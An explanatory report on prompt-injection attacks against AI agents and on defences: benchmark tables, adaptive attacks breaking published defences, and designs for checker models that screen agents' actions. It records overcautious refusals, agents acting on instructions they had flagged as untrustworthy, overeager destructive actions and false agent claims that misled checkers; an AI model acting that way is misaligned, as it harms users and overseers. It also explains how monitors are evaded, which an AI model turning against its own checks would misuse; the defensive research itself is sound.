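He and colleagues tested these kinds of defence, except instruction ranking, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated banking, travel, office and messaging tasks. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the action the attacker wanted. A static attack is written in advance without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attack is one the attacker revises after seeing how the defence behaves.

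The table gives their averages for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The last column is the share of adaptive-attack runs in which the agent still completed the user's task. RETA is the researchers' own defence.

| Defence | Type | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | User's task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | Marking | 29.1% | 28.3% | 62.1% |
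| Sandwiching | Marking | 17.1% | 16.3% | 65.0% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 10.3% | 27.9% | 56.7% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 3.3% | 33.8% | 65.4% |
| DataSentinel | Hidden test | 23.4% | 27.9% | 66.3% |
| MELON | Hidden test | 3.9% | 20.8% | 59.6% |
| MetaSecAlign | Attack training | 3.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| RETA | Attack training with reasoning | 2.9% | 2.9% | 55.8% |

Defenders can also use hidden tests, which have the agent repeat a secret string or run it a second time out of the attacker's sight. The tests raise an alarm if the retrieved text changes the result.

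PIGuard looked like one of the best defences against static attacks, but against adaptive attacks the agent did no better with it than with no defence. Marking's results barely changed between the two tests, mostly because it hadn't worked very well against static attacks either.

These figures are averages over several attack methods, and a real attacker would use whichever works best. When He and colleagues counted only the most successful method against each defence, the average attack success rate on Qwen3-4B rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. Static attacks rarely succeeded against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks on this group had success rates of up to 50.0%. Other researchers had already broken twelve published defences with adaptive attacks.

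The static tests used 420 cases, but adaptive attacks are expensive, so He and colleagues ran those on only 40, which they chose because the undefended agent was already vulnerable there. These harder cases could explain some of the rise between the columns, but they probably aren't the main explanation, because the undefended agent's rate hardly changed while PIGuard's rose tenfold. With 40 cases, a single case moves the result for one attack method by 2.5 percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little.

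### Checking the action against the user's task

He and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. One is that the defences judge the retrieved text by its wording, its structure or its effect on a hidden test, but don't check whether the agent's next action follows from what the user asked. Since the attacker controls the text, they can pursue the same goal while changing the features that the defence examines.

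The other cause is how developers generate attacks for training. An automated attacker rewarded for each success tends to find one method that works and repeat it with small variations. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on such attacks, most of which followed two templates. The model's failure rate against one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

RETA, short for reasoning-enabled task alignment, addresses both causes in two stages of training:

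1. An attacker model writes injections against an undefended copy of the agent, and the system stores every one that succeeds. A second model describes the strategy behind each injection and scores from 1 to 5 how fully a running catalogue of earlier strategies explains it. The attacker's novelty reward is 1 − (score − 1)/4, so a thoroughly familiar strategy earns nothing and an entirely new one earns 1. Every 50 training steps, the system updates the catalogue with successful strategies that had scored 1 or 2.
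2. The defending agent trains on the stored attacks. After each tool result it must reason in writing before it acts, identifying any content that tries to redirect it and checking that its planned tool calls follow from the user's task alone. It earns separate rewards for rejecting the attacker's task, completing the user's and reasoning properly. The reasoning reward has the lowest weight of the three, so that a good explanation can't make up for a bad action.

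In a separate test, the novelty reward modestly reduced the defender's failure rate on attacks outside the training set, from 25% to 20%. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded 50.0% of the time against a defender trained only on static examples, 17.5% when the varied attacks were added, and 7.5%, or three cases in 40, against the full method. RETA had only a small advantage on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the six adaptive attacks succeeded 3.75% of the time on average, compared with 5.00% for MetaSecAlign.

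RETA also makes the agent less useful. On Qwen3-4B it completed 55.8% of user tasks under adaptive attack, the lowest figure in the table. When He and colleagues examined the failures, they found that the agent sometimes refused to use any data from a tool result, even when the task required it. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in an email, for example, the amount has to come from the email. In other runs the agent wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway, so written reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it.

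Comparing actions with the user's task seems a better basis for a defence than looking for suspicious text, because the attacker in a prompt injection can't rewrite the task. It works less well for the airline, since RETA assumes that the user is trustworthy, and a customer who wants a free flight writes the task that the agent would check its actions against. A planted note falsely saying that nobody has flown is also a problem. The customer asked to cancel, so the action would still match the task.

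### What newer models withstand

He and colleagues worked with small models, but large commercial models resist prompt injection much better. The figures below are for models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May and September 2026. Both companies have since released successors.

| Model | Test | Attacks | Attempts | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect-injection tests | Generated by GPT-Red | Average per query | 0.21% |
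| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect-injection tests | Generated by GPT-Red | Average per query | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan: coding, tools, computer use | 1,810 attacks from earlier contests | Up to 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, without safeguards | Adaptive | Per attempt | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | Adaptive | Per attempt | 0.5% |

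The rows come from different tests, so they don't rank the companies. OpenAI reports the Astra results, and Cross reports the GPT-6 Sol result. Attacks on Astra succeeded 0.21% of the time, a large improvement on the 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same internal test. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so the test may over-represent the kinds of attack it was trained on. Model size doesn't explain everything, since TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives slightly lower attack success rates for the other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, than for Sol.

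The Gray Swan result is useful because the attacks came from outside OpenAI. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, collected them in contests earlier in 2026. The 8.5% estimates how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%. The test was static because the attacks predate Astra, and an attacker who could study Astra might succeed more often.

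Anthropic's figures involve attackers that adapt. Digital Applied (2026) reports a lower figure for Fable 5 in coding than the 2.09% for Opus 4.8. In the browser results, VentureBeat reports that nearly a third of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded without added safeguards, and that safeguards outside the main model stopped almost all of these.

Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. In February 2026, as VentureBeat reported, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a system with a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had had the same independent 17.8% chance, ten would have been enough to reach 86%. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios were easy to break and others very hard. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts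 on the same model failed.

A newer model isn't always harder to attack. On OpenAI's test of known attacks against connectors, which link a model to outside services, GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, compared with 0.998 for the earlier GPT-5.4. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, before releasing GPT-6.2 in November 2026, OpenAI found that the model's resistance to jailbreaks had got worse and changed what the models refuse, which only partly made up for the loss. An operator who replaces the model inside an agent therefore needs to repeat the attack tests, even if the new model is better at the job.

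## Why measured error rates do not carry over from accidents to attacks

An airline that has run its agent on a few thousand ordinary requests knows roughly how often the agent proposes a forbidden cancellation and how often the checker lets one through. Those two rates don't predict what happens when a dishonest customer gets in touch, and the reasons are easiest to see in the arithmetic that combines the rates.

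### The arithmetic of an accident rate

Let *p* be the chance that the agent slips at any one step, and *m* the checker's false-negative rate, the share of bad actions it lets through. A violation needs both a slip and a miss, so its chance at each step is *pm*. Over *n* steps, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *pm*)ⁿ

If the agent slips at 1% of steps, the checker misses 10% of slips and the job takes 50 steps, the chance that at least one slip gets through is about 4.9%. Without the checker it would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. Even a fairly poor checker, one that misses one bad action in ten, therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about eight.

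The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- The failures come from ordinary tasks. Both rates are averages over the requests the airline tested, and they hold only while future requests look similar.
- The agent's errors and the checker's errors are roughly independent. Multiplying *p* by *m* presumes that whatever misled the agent won't also mislead the checker.
- The evidence the checker reads is true. If the reservation record shows that nobody has flown, then nobody has.

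These assumptions can also fail by accident, because customers' habits change, two models can share a blind spot, and databases contain mistakes. These failures tend to happen at a steady rate, and an operator who tests the agent and the checker together on real sessions will have counted most of them. But an attacker can make any of the three assumptions fail on purpose.

### Choosing the input

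For the airline's faulty cancellation plan, which never checks whether anyone has flown, *p* is tiny over ordinary requests but 1 for a customer who knows about the flaw. The checker has the same problem. If it misses 10% of bad actions, it probably misses particular kinds, and an attacker who learns which kinds can use only those.

Staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, measured the effect of that choice on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that resisted known attacks well. According to NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest attack already in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. The staff and British colleagues then developed new attacks for this model using a random part of the benchmark's office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the remaining office tasks. The new attacks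 also worked in the banking, travel and messaging settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's setting.

The user's request also affects the rate. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted tasks by how much the user leaves open. Some users specify the action and all its details, some name the action and let the agent find the details, and some just ask the agent to do whatever a document says. Attacks succeeded far more often on the last kind of request. Ma and colleagues point out that people typically delegate details, so a benchmark full of precise requests will give a rate that is too low for most users.

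### One input, two failures

Suppose the attacker finds an input that misleads both the agent and the checker. For that input, *m* approaches 1 and the second layer adds no protection. The formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the risk in the worked example returns to 39.5%. Even that figure is too low, because the attacker has also raised *p*, and if *p* is close to 1, a single step is enough for the attack to succeed.

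In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that screen an agent's input. Their attacks got past the target model and every classifier, even when they combined several classifiers. Many of the successful attack texts looked harmless out of context, so a classifier could have caught them only by also blocking a lot of ordinary text.

Two layers should share fewer weaknesses if they examine different things. Anthropic relies on this in its own products, where a set of "probes" inspects incoming tool results and a classifier judges outgoing actions. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both independently. The design is sensible, but only measurement can establish whether the layers fail independently, and the probes' record shows that a miss rate can change a lot.

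The security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker called Shade, and later a stronger version with longer and more varied training. Anthropic reported in September 2026 how both versions performed on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The last column divides the success rate with probes by the rate without them, which gives a rough value for *m*.

| Model | Attacker | Success without probes | Success with probes | Share the probes let through |
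| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Earlier Shade | 2.68% | 0.39% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Stronger Shade | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Earlier Shade | 0.30% | 0.09% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stronger Shade | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

The measured success rate was four times the figure of about 4% that an operator would have predicted by multiplying the probes' 20% from the Opus 5 test by Sonnet 5's 19.47%. One plausible explanation is that the attacks subtle enough to fool Sonnet 5, the harder target, were mostly ones that the probes couldn't recognise either. The 30% is uncertain because the earlier Sonnet 5 figures come from only a couple of dozen successes, but the 81% is based on more than a few cases.

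Guardrails can also weaken one another. Anthropic runs a separate classifier that detects dangerous cybersecurity content and reroutes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, it rerouted about 64% of the requests sent to Claude Fable 5.1. Without probes, 56.87% of the attacks succeeded, all of them through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The classifier also rerouted some of the Opus 5 requests in the table, though the stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 5 directly as well.

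### False evidence

A checker can apply its rule perfectly and still approve a forbidden cancellation. The airline's specification allows a cancellation only if an earlier check on the same booking returned "true". If somebody has falsified the record that check relied on, the trace still satisfies the formula and the cancellation goes ahead. The checker's false-negative rate on unfalsified records, even if it is zero, does not measure how often this happens.

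Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, measured how much difference a dishonest customer makes. They took 20 airline tasks from τ-bench in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, and ran each one four times with two kinds of simulated customer. The plain customer just asked for it, while the strategic customer had studied the policy and planned what to tell the agent and what to leave out. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played both the agent and the customer.

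The plain customer got the agent to take the forbidden action in 42.5% of single tries, and the strategic customer in 70.0%. Within four tries, the rates were 60.0% and 85.0%. The requests, the agent and the policy were identical, so the difference comes entirely from the customer's conduct. A well-known general-purpose jailbreak succeeded 35.0% of the time, less often than plain asking. An airline that tested its agent with such jailbreaks would have concluded that attackers were less of a problem than ordinary customers.

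Nakash and colleagues also tested simple defences, the best of which repeated the relevant parts of the policy before each of the agent's replies. The better defences kept failure rates lower than the others did against plain customers, however many tries the customer had. But against strategic customers, the failure rates converged over repeated tries, and by the fourth try even the best defence had failed on more than 80% of the tasks, averaged over five agent models.

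The percentages are out of date, since Kang and colleagues' tests showed that newer agents refuse forbidden requests much more reliably than GPT-4o did. They also come from only 20 tasks, and the strategic customer had the full text of the policy, which not every company publishes. The size of the gap for a current model is therefore unknown. The retail half of the study suggests that giving the agent a tool to check the customer's claims narrows it. There, the agent had to verify the customer's identity with a tool before doing anything sensitive, and the strategic customer got past GPT-4o in only 2.5% of single tries. Such a tool makes lying less useful only if the agent uses it, and the customer still got past the open model Qwen2.5 in 31.7% of tries under the same rule.

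### One success is enough

Let *q* be the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds. In *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With *q* at 1%, this comes to 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

Researchers therefore need different metrics for reliability and for attacks. Pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, suits reliability because an airline wants its agent to handle every honest customer's request correctly. An attacker needs only one success, so pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, suits attacks. The attacker's pass@k is 1 minus the agent's pass^k for resisting attacks. If an agent resists a single attempt 99% of the time, it resists all of 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time, so the attacker's pass@100 is 63%.

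To estimate pass@k from *n* runs of which *c* succeeded, Nakash and colleagues use

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs out of *a*. If one run in four succeeds, pass@1 is 25% and pass@2 is 50%.

Real attempts are seldom independent. The table compares measured results with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Claude Opus 4.5 figures, which are from a Gray Swan test in November 2025.

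| Target | Source | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | NIST | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, strategic customer | Nakash and colleagues | 70.0% | 4 | 99% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The Decoder | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | Anthropic, July 2026 | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |

The formula overshoots every time because *q* is an average over scenarios with different success rates. Anthropic's July test of Opus 5 on computers with a graphical interface is an extreme case. About 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same one of 14 scenarios. The attacker's success rate in that scenario was about 7.5% per attempt, and making more attempts in the other 13 scenarios gained nothing.

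For a given average, uneven scenarios always produce a lower pass@k than even ones, so the formula gives an upper limit on what blind repetition achieves. But an attacker who can choose the scenario will choose the weak one, where the average is far too low an estimate. And an attacker who learns from each failure isn't repeating the same attempt, so *q* rises as the attack goes on.

### Twelve defences tested again

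Nasr and colleagues tested what such learning can achieve. They took twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Against each defence they ran a loop in which an attacker proposes inputs, scores them on the defended system and uses the scores to write better ones. The attacker was a program using one of three search methods in some tests and a person in others, with more than 500 people taking part in an online contest.

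Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, and Sandwiching, which repeats the user's task, had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's static attacks, but they let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues found no difference between the attacks that worked with these prompts and those that worked without them. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% for static attacks to 96% for adaptive ones. MELON, which runs the agent twice, failed to stop 76% of attacks by an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95% by one who knew how it worked.

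The benchmarks differed between defences, so these percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They also depend on the attacker. PIGuard, an input classifier, failed against 71% of Nasr and colleagues' attacks but only 28% of those by Ma and colleagues, whose attacker used fewer resources. Both groups used adaptive attacks, but on different models. Describing a defence as "tested against adaptive attacks" is therefore not very informative without saying what the attacker could see and how hard they tried.

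Measured error rates also depend on who does the testing. Research on image classifiers went through the same cycle some years earlier, and Ma and colleagues recall that one later study broke thirteen defences that their designers had already tested adaptively. An automated attacker may also be less capable than a human one. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, the best search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively broke every one. *MetaPI* (2026) found that one GPT model had a success rate of only 29% as an attacker because its safety training made it refuse to write the attacks. A developer who relied on that model for testing would have mistaken its refusals for evidence that the defence worked.

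*MetaPI* still found no existing defence that kept the agent both useful and secure under adaptive attack. Anthropic's results for its newest models are sometimes better, but they also depend on which attacker it reports. In July 2026, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts on Opus 5. The September figure, which also counted requests handed to the older model, was 2.68%. On the same 40 scenarios, the stronger version of Shade had a success rate of 90.93%.

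### What holds a real attacker back

Few attackers have that kind of help. Gray Swan optimised Shade on the same scenarios that Anthropic then used for the test, and Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks discovery with each attempt. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, without trying to be realistic, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

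For an operator, though, the cost of an attack matters. If a defence makes an attack cost thousands of dollars, that is enough to stop somebody who only wants a free flight. The same defence may be worthless for a company's payroll system, where an attacker could gain far more than the attack costs.

Rate limits have a calculable effect. If *q* is 1% and the operator allows ten attempts, the attacker's chance is 9.6%. Detection can do about as well. Suppose every failed attempt carries a chance *d* of getting the attacker caught and shut out. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

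*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*)

With *q* at 1% and *d* at 5%, an attacker with one account has about a 17% chance of succeeding, whereas an attacker whom nobody was watching would be certain to succeed eventually. If the attacker can use ten accounts, the chance rises to 84%, so the effectiveness of a limit on attempts depends on how well the operator can recognise the same person across accounts.

Both measures also miss some attacks. An attacker can develop the input on a different system, where failures have no consequences, and use it on the real target once. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, though some models failed far more often than others. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models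 were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones.

An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. If they send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and the agent reading each inbox has a 1% chance of obeying, about ten agents will obey, and no user will have seen more than one attempt. Only the mail provider or the company that runs the agents can notice the pattern.

The attacker also doesn't need many resources. The one in Ma and colleagues' study doesn't know which defence it faces or what the user will ask. It sees only which of its attacks succeeded, and makes a small number of revisions with an ordinary commercial model. Five defences had stopped almost all the static attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but this attacker got through all of them except Progent, which restricts the tool calls the agent may make.

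The objection is right that the 90% figures shouldn't be read as forecasts. But the near-zero figures aren't reliable forecasts either, because even quite modest attackers do much better than the static tests imply.

### What a static test is good for

Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and a bad result is conclusive because a defence that fails against old attacks will fail against new ones. They can also show how much a defence reduces the agent's ability to complete tasks. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) ran the classifier PromptGuard 2 on an agent using Google's Gemma model. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%. Part of the apparent gain in security probably came from the agent doing less.

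Their own defence avoids this. A frozen copy of the model writes practice tasks, solves them, and writes injections to plant in the tool results. A second copy, reading the text with the injections, is trained to predict the same next token as the frozen copy predicts from the clean text. This training penalises any reaction to the planted text, but the model can still act on legitimate guidance, such as an email containing a code it needs for the next step. Attack success on AgentDojo dropped to 1.0%, and task completion under attack rose to 80.5%. Without an attack, the agent completed 83.5% of its tasks, compared with 84.5% before the training.

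Dhouib and colleagues claim this robustness only for static attacks. They also tried a published program that searches for adaptive attacks, but for most combinations of model and defence it never succeeded. They left this out of their results because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". The program improves its attacks by comparing those that work with those that don't, so when none work, it has no basis for improving them. The failures may therefore be due to a strong defence or to the search lacking a first success to build on.

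If *q* were 1%, 300 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time, so 300 straight failures are good evidence that *q* is below 1%. Similarly, 6,000 straight failures are good evidence that it is below 0.05%. But these bounds apply only to the kinds of attempts the tester made, and a better attacker would make different ones. In June 2026, after some 6,000 attempts on an agent had failed in a public challenge, Willison (2026) wrote that training against prompt injection did seem to be making these attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying an agent anywhere that a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

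## What a checking model should be allowed to read

A language-model checker decides by reading text, some of which an attacker may have written. If the airline's checker reads the whole conversation, it can see whether the customer agreed to the cancellation, but it also sees the customer's story about a supervisor. If it reads only the proposed call, the story can't influence it, but it can't tell whether the customer agreed. Developers have handled this tradeoff in quite different ways.

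### What a checker loses without the history

The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Suppose an agent does this for one customer but not for another, and the two booking calls are identical. Only the first booking complies with the policy, but a checker that reads only the call must treat both the same way.

Kang and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Let *A* be the proposed call, *H* the conversation and tool results before it, and *Y* a variable that is 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Write *p*(*H*, *A*) for the probability that the call complies, given both. A checker that sees only *A* gives the call a score *g*(*A*) between 0 and 1, and its penalty is the squared error (*Y* − *g*(*A*))². The lowest average penalty it can achieve is

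E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p*(*H*, *A*) | *A*)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history. The second is the excess risk from leaving the history out. Without the history, the best score the checker can give is the average of *p* over all histories that lead to the same call, and the variance measures how far individual cases lie from that average.

If customers had agreed before 80% of a set of identical booking calls, a checker with the history could identify those calls, and its penalty would be zero. Without the history, its best score is 0.8 for every call, which gives an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If it has to allow or block, allowing every call is wrong 20% of the time and blocking every call is wrong 80% of the time. A more capable model would do no better, because the information is missing from its input.

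This affects most of the airline's rules. Kang and colleagues divided the policy into 43 requirements and found that 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier tool result, including all five that govern cancellations.

The theorem compares ideal checkers, which give each piece of text the weight it deserves. Extra text can't harm them, because they can ignore whatever is irrelevant or false. A language-model checker sometimes gives false text too much weight, so extra text can make its verdict worse.

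Good models use context well when it is accurate. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight checkers on the same operations with different evidence of permission, such as a delegation that was still active or one that had been withdrawn. Half of the 160 cases were permitted, so a checker that always gave the same answer would get half of them wrong. Two checkers got every case right. A third, a model trained to recognise harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, probably because a refund or a file transfer doesn't look harmful in itself.

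### Reading the whole conversation

PolicyGuard, the checker that Kang and colleagues built, reads nearly everything the agent reads. It lets the agent look things up freely and steps in only when the agent proposes a change to the database:

1. The harness holds the call. It sends a second model the call, the full policy, a checklist for that tool, and the conversation so far with its tool results.
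2. The second model marks each item on the checklist as met or not met.
3. It passes or blocks the call. An unmet item doesn't force a block if the policy doesn't require it in the circumstances.
4. If it blocks the call, it tells the agent in one to three sentences what is missing and what to do next, for instance to offer insurance and ask the customer to confirm.

A language model writes the checklists from the policy. Kang and colleagues compared the checklists with the policy and found that 34 of the 43 requirements were stated exactly, eight were stated partly and one was missing. The missing requirement was the ban on changing cabin class after the passenger has flown part of the trip. The checker also receives the policy, so it may still catch violations of requirements that the checklist omits.

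PolicyGuard raised pass^4 on the 50 airline tasks by 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4, 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each checker ran on the same model as its agent. The gains amount to 15 more tasks handled reliably across the three agents, including 13 where the agent should refuse. With the checker, all three agents refused reliably on all 24 tasks that call for refusal. On tasks that require a change, Sonnet gained two and the others gained none. Kang and colleagues tested the benchmark's retail and telecom settings only with GPT 5.4, which gained one task out of 114 in each.

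Some of the benefit seems to come from giving the decision to a separate model call. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own proposed changes using the same policy and checklist, the gain was 4 points instead of 12.

Kang and colleagues tested how much the conversation mattered by removing it from a simpler version of the checker that had no checklist. This version still received the policy, the agent's calls and their results, but none of the messages between the customer and the agent. With the conversation, GPT 5.4 had completed 26% of its attempts at tasks that require a change. Without it, no legitimate change went through in 104 runs, because the checker could not tell whether the customer had consented. Results on the refusal tasks improved slightly, as they would with any checker that blocks everything. The experiment removed both sides of the conversation, so it can't show whether the checker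 needed the agent's messages or only the customer's.

An operator who looked only at the forbidden actions would have preferred the useless version. Jing and colleagues found a similar problem with a small model that had to give its verdict in a structured format. In one test, none of the 80 forbidden operations got through, but the harness blocked 58 of them because the model's answer was unusable. Only ten of the 80 lawful operations got through.

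### When the checker accepts a false claim

PolicyGuard's access to the conversation also caused errors. In the main airline tests, it approved two forbidden changes because it accepted a false claim by the agent. In one case, the agent said that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference. In the other, it said that a flight was running on the requested date. The database rejected both changes, so they did no damage. PolicyGuard's instructions told it not to rely on the customer's claims but did not mention the agent's.

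No attacker was involved in these cases. The agent made a mistake, and the checker repeated it after reading the agent's account. A checker that reads the agent's account is more likely to fail when the agent does.

More context doesn't prevent excessive caution either. A customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", and a checker running on Gemini blocked the change because the reply wasn't just "yes".

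Kang and colleagues also ran three probes on the 24 refusal tasks in which someone tried to deceive the agent and the checker. They used GPT 5.4 as both agent and checker.

| Probe | Reliable without the checker | Reliable with PolicyGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Customer claims a supervisor approved | 18 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Customer claims to have completed the checks earlier | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
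| "Pre-approved" note in tool results | 16 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

The checker helped in every row, though it lost three tasks because of the false supervisor. When the note was planted, a change reached the database in two of 96 runs with the checker and 11 without it. Kang and colleagues read the checker's reasoning in those two runs and found that it had explicitly rejected the note in one and made an unrelated error about eligibility in the other.

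These attacks were static. Adaptive attacks did much better against other defences, so the table is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do. Kang and colleagues are cautious about the planted note in particular, because the checker's instructions don't separate the database's own fields from a note that somebody has added.

### Withholding the agent's explanation

Claude Code's automatic checker, part of a feature called auto mode, reads much less. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's messages, the descriptions the agent attaches to its calls, and all tool results.

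Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what the checker reads so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. An agent might justify a deletion by writing that the user had implicitly approved it or that the target belonged to the agent, and either claim could be persuasive but wrong. Removing tool results keeps planted instructions away from the checker, which can often judge a call without those results. If instructions on a web page lead the agent to try to send the user's passwords to an unknown server, the checker can block the call without reading the page, because the user never asked for it.

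This is a drawback when the user's request is vague. When the user asked the agent to "cancel my job", the checker could see which job the agent chose, but not whether the agent got the job's number from a query or made it up.

Anthropic tried two other versions of the checker. One also read the agent's messages and tool results, and it did worse on a set of real overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the extra text made the session harder to follow and let the agent's view of events influence the verdict. The other version read only tool calls. It missed the fewest bad actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. This agrees with the PolicyGuard experiment, where removing the conversation also removed the evidence of permission.

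The checker works in two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material, reasons about it in writing and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use, the 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
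| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only actions that the first would have blocked, so it can release those actions but can't catch any that the first stage missed. It reduced needless blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it also released some dangerous actions.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for accidental damage, but it comes from about nine misses out of 52, so its 95% interval is wide, at roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that a person or a later review noticed, so it may leave out subtler ones. The March figures are for a checker running on Sonnet 4.6, but Claude Code now uses Sonnet 5 by default.

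### Mistaken consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server, and the checker treated the request as permission. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

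Withholding more text from the checker would not fix this, because the misleading evidence was in the user's own message, which the checker has to read to know what the user wants. Anthropic tried changing the checker's instructions and reported that every fix it found did more harm than good.

Anthropic's current documentation for the product sets a stricter standard. A user who wants to clear a block must name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough, and an approval normally covers one action. If the user sets a limit, such as telling the agent not to deploy until they have reviewed the code, the checker enforces it until the user lifts it. But the checker finds that limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that set it. Anthropic advises users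 who need a firm guarantee to write a rule that the program enforces.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests and reported a false-negative rate of 81%. This isn't an estimate for ordinary use, where most requests are clearer. Part of the problem was that many of the risky changes never reached the checker. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check, on the grounds that the user can review and reverse those edits later. But an agent can sometimes get the same result by editing a file as by running a command, so which actions get checked matters as much as what the checker reads.

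### Checkers in Chrome and Codex

Google chose a similarly isolated design for the agent in its Chrome browser, which can shop or fill in forms for a user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planner model that reads web pages and proposes each action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If it rejects an action, it gives the planner feedback, and after repeated failures the planner can return control to the user.

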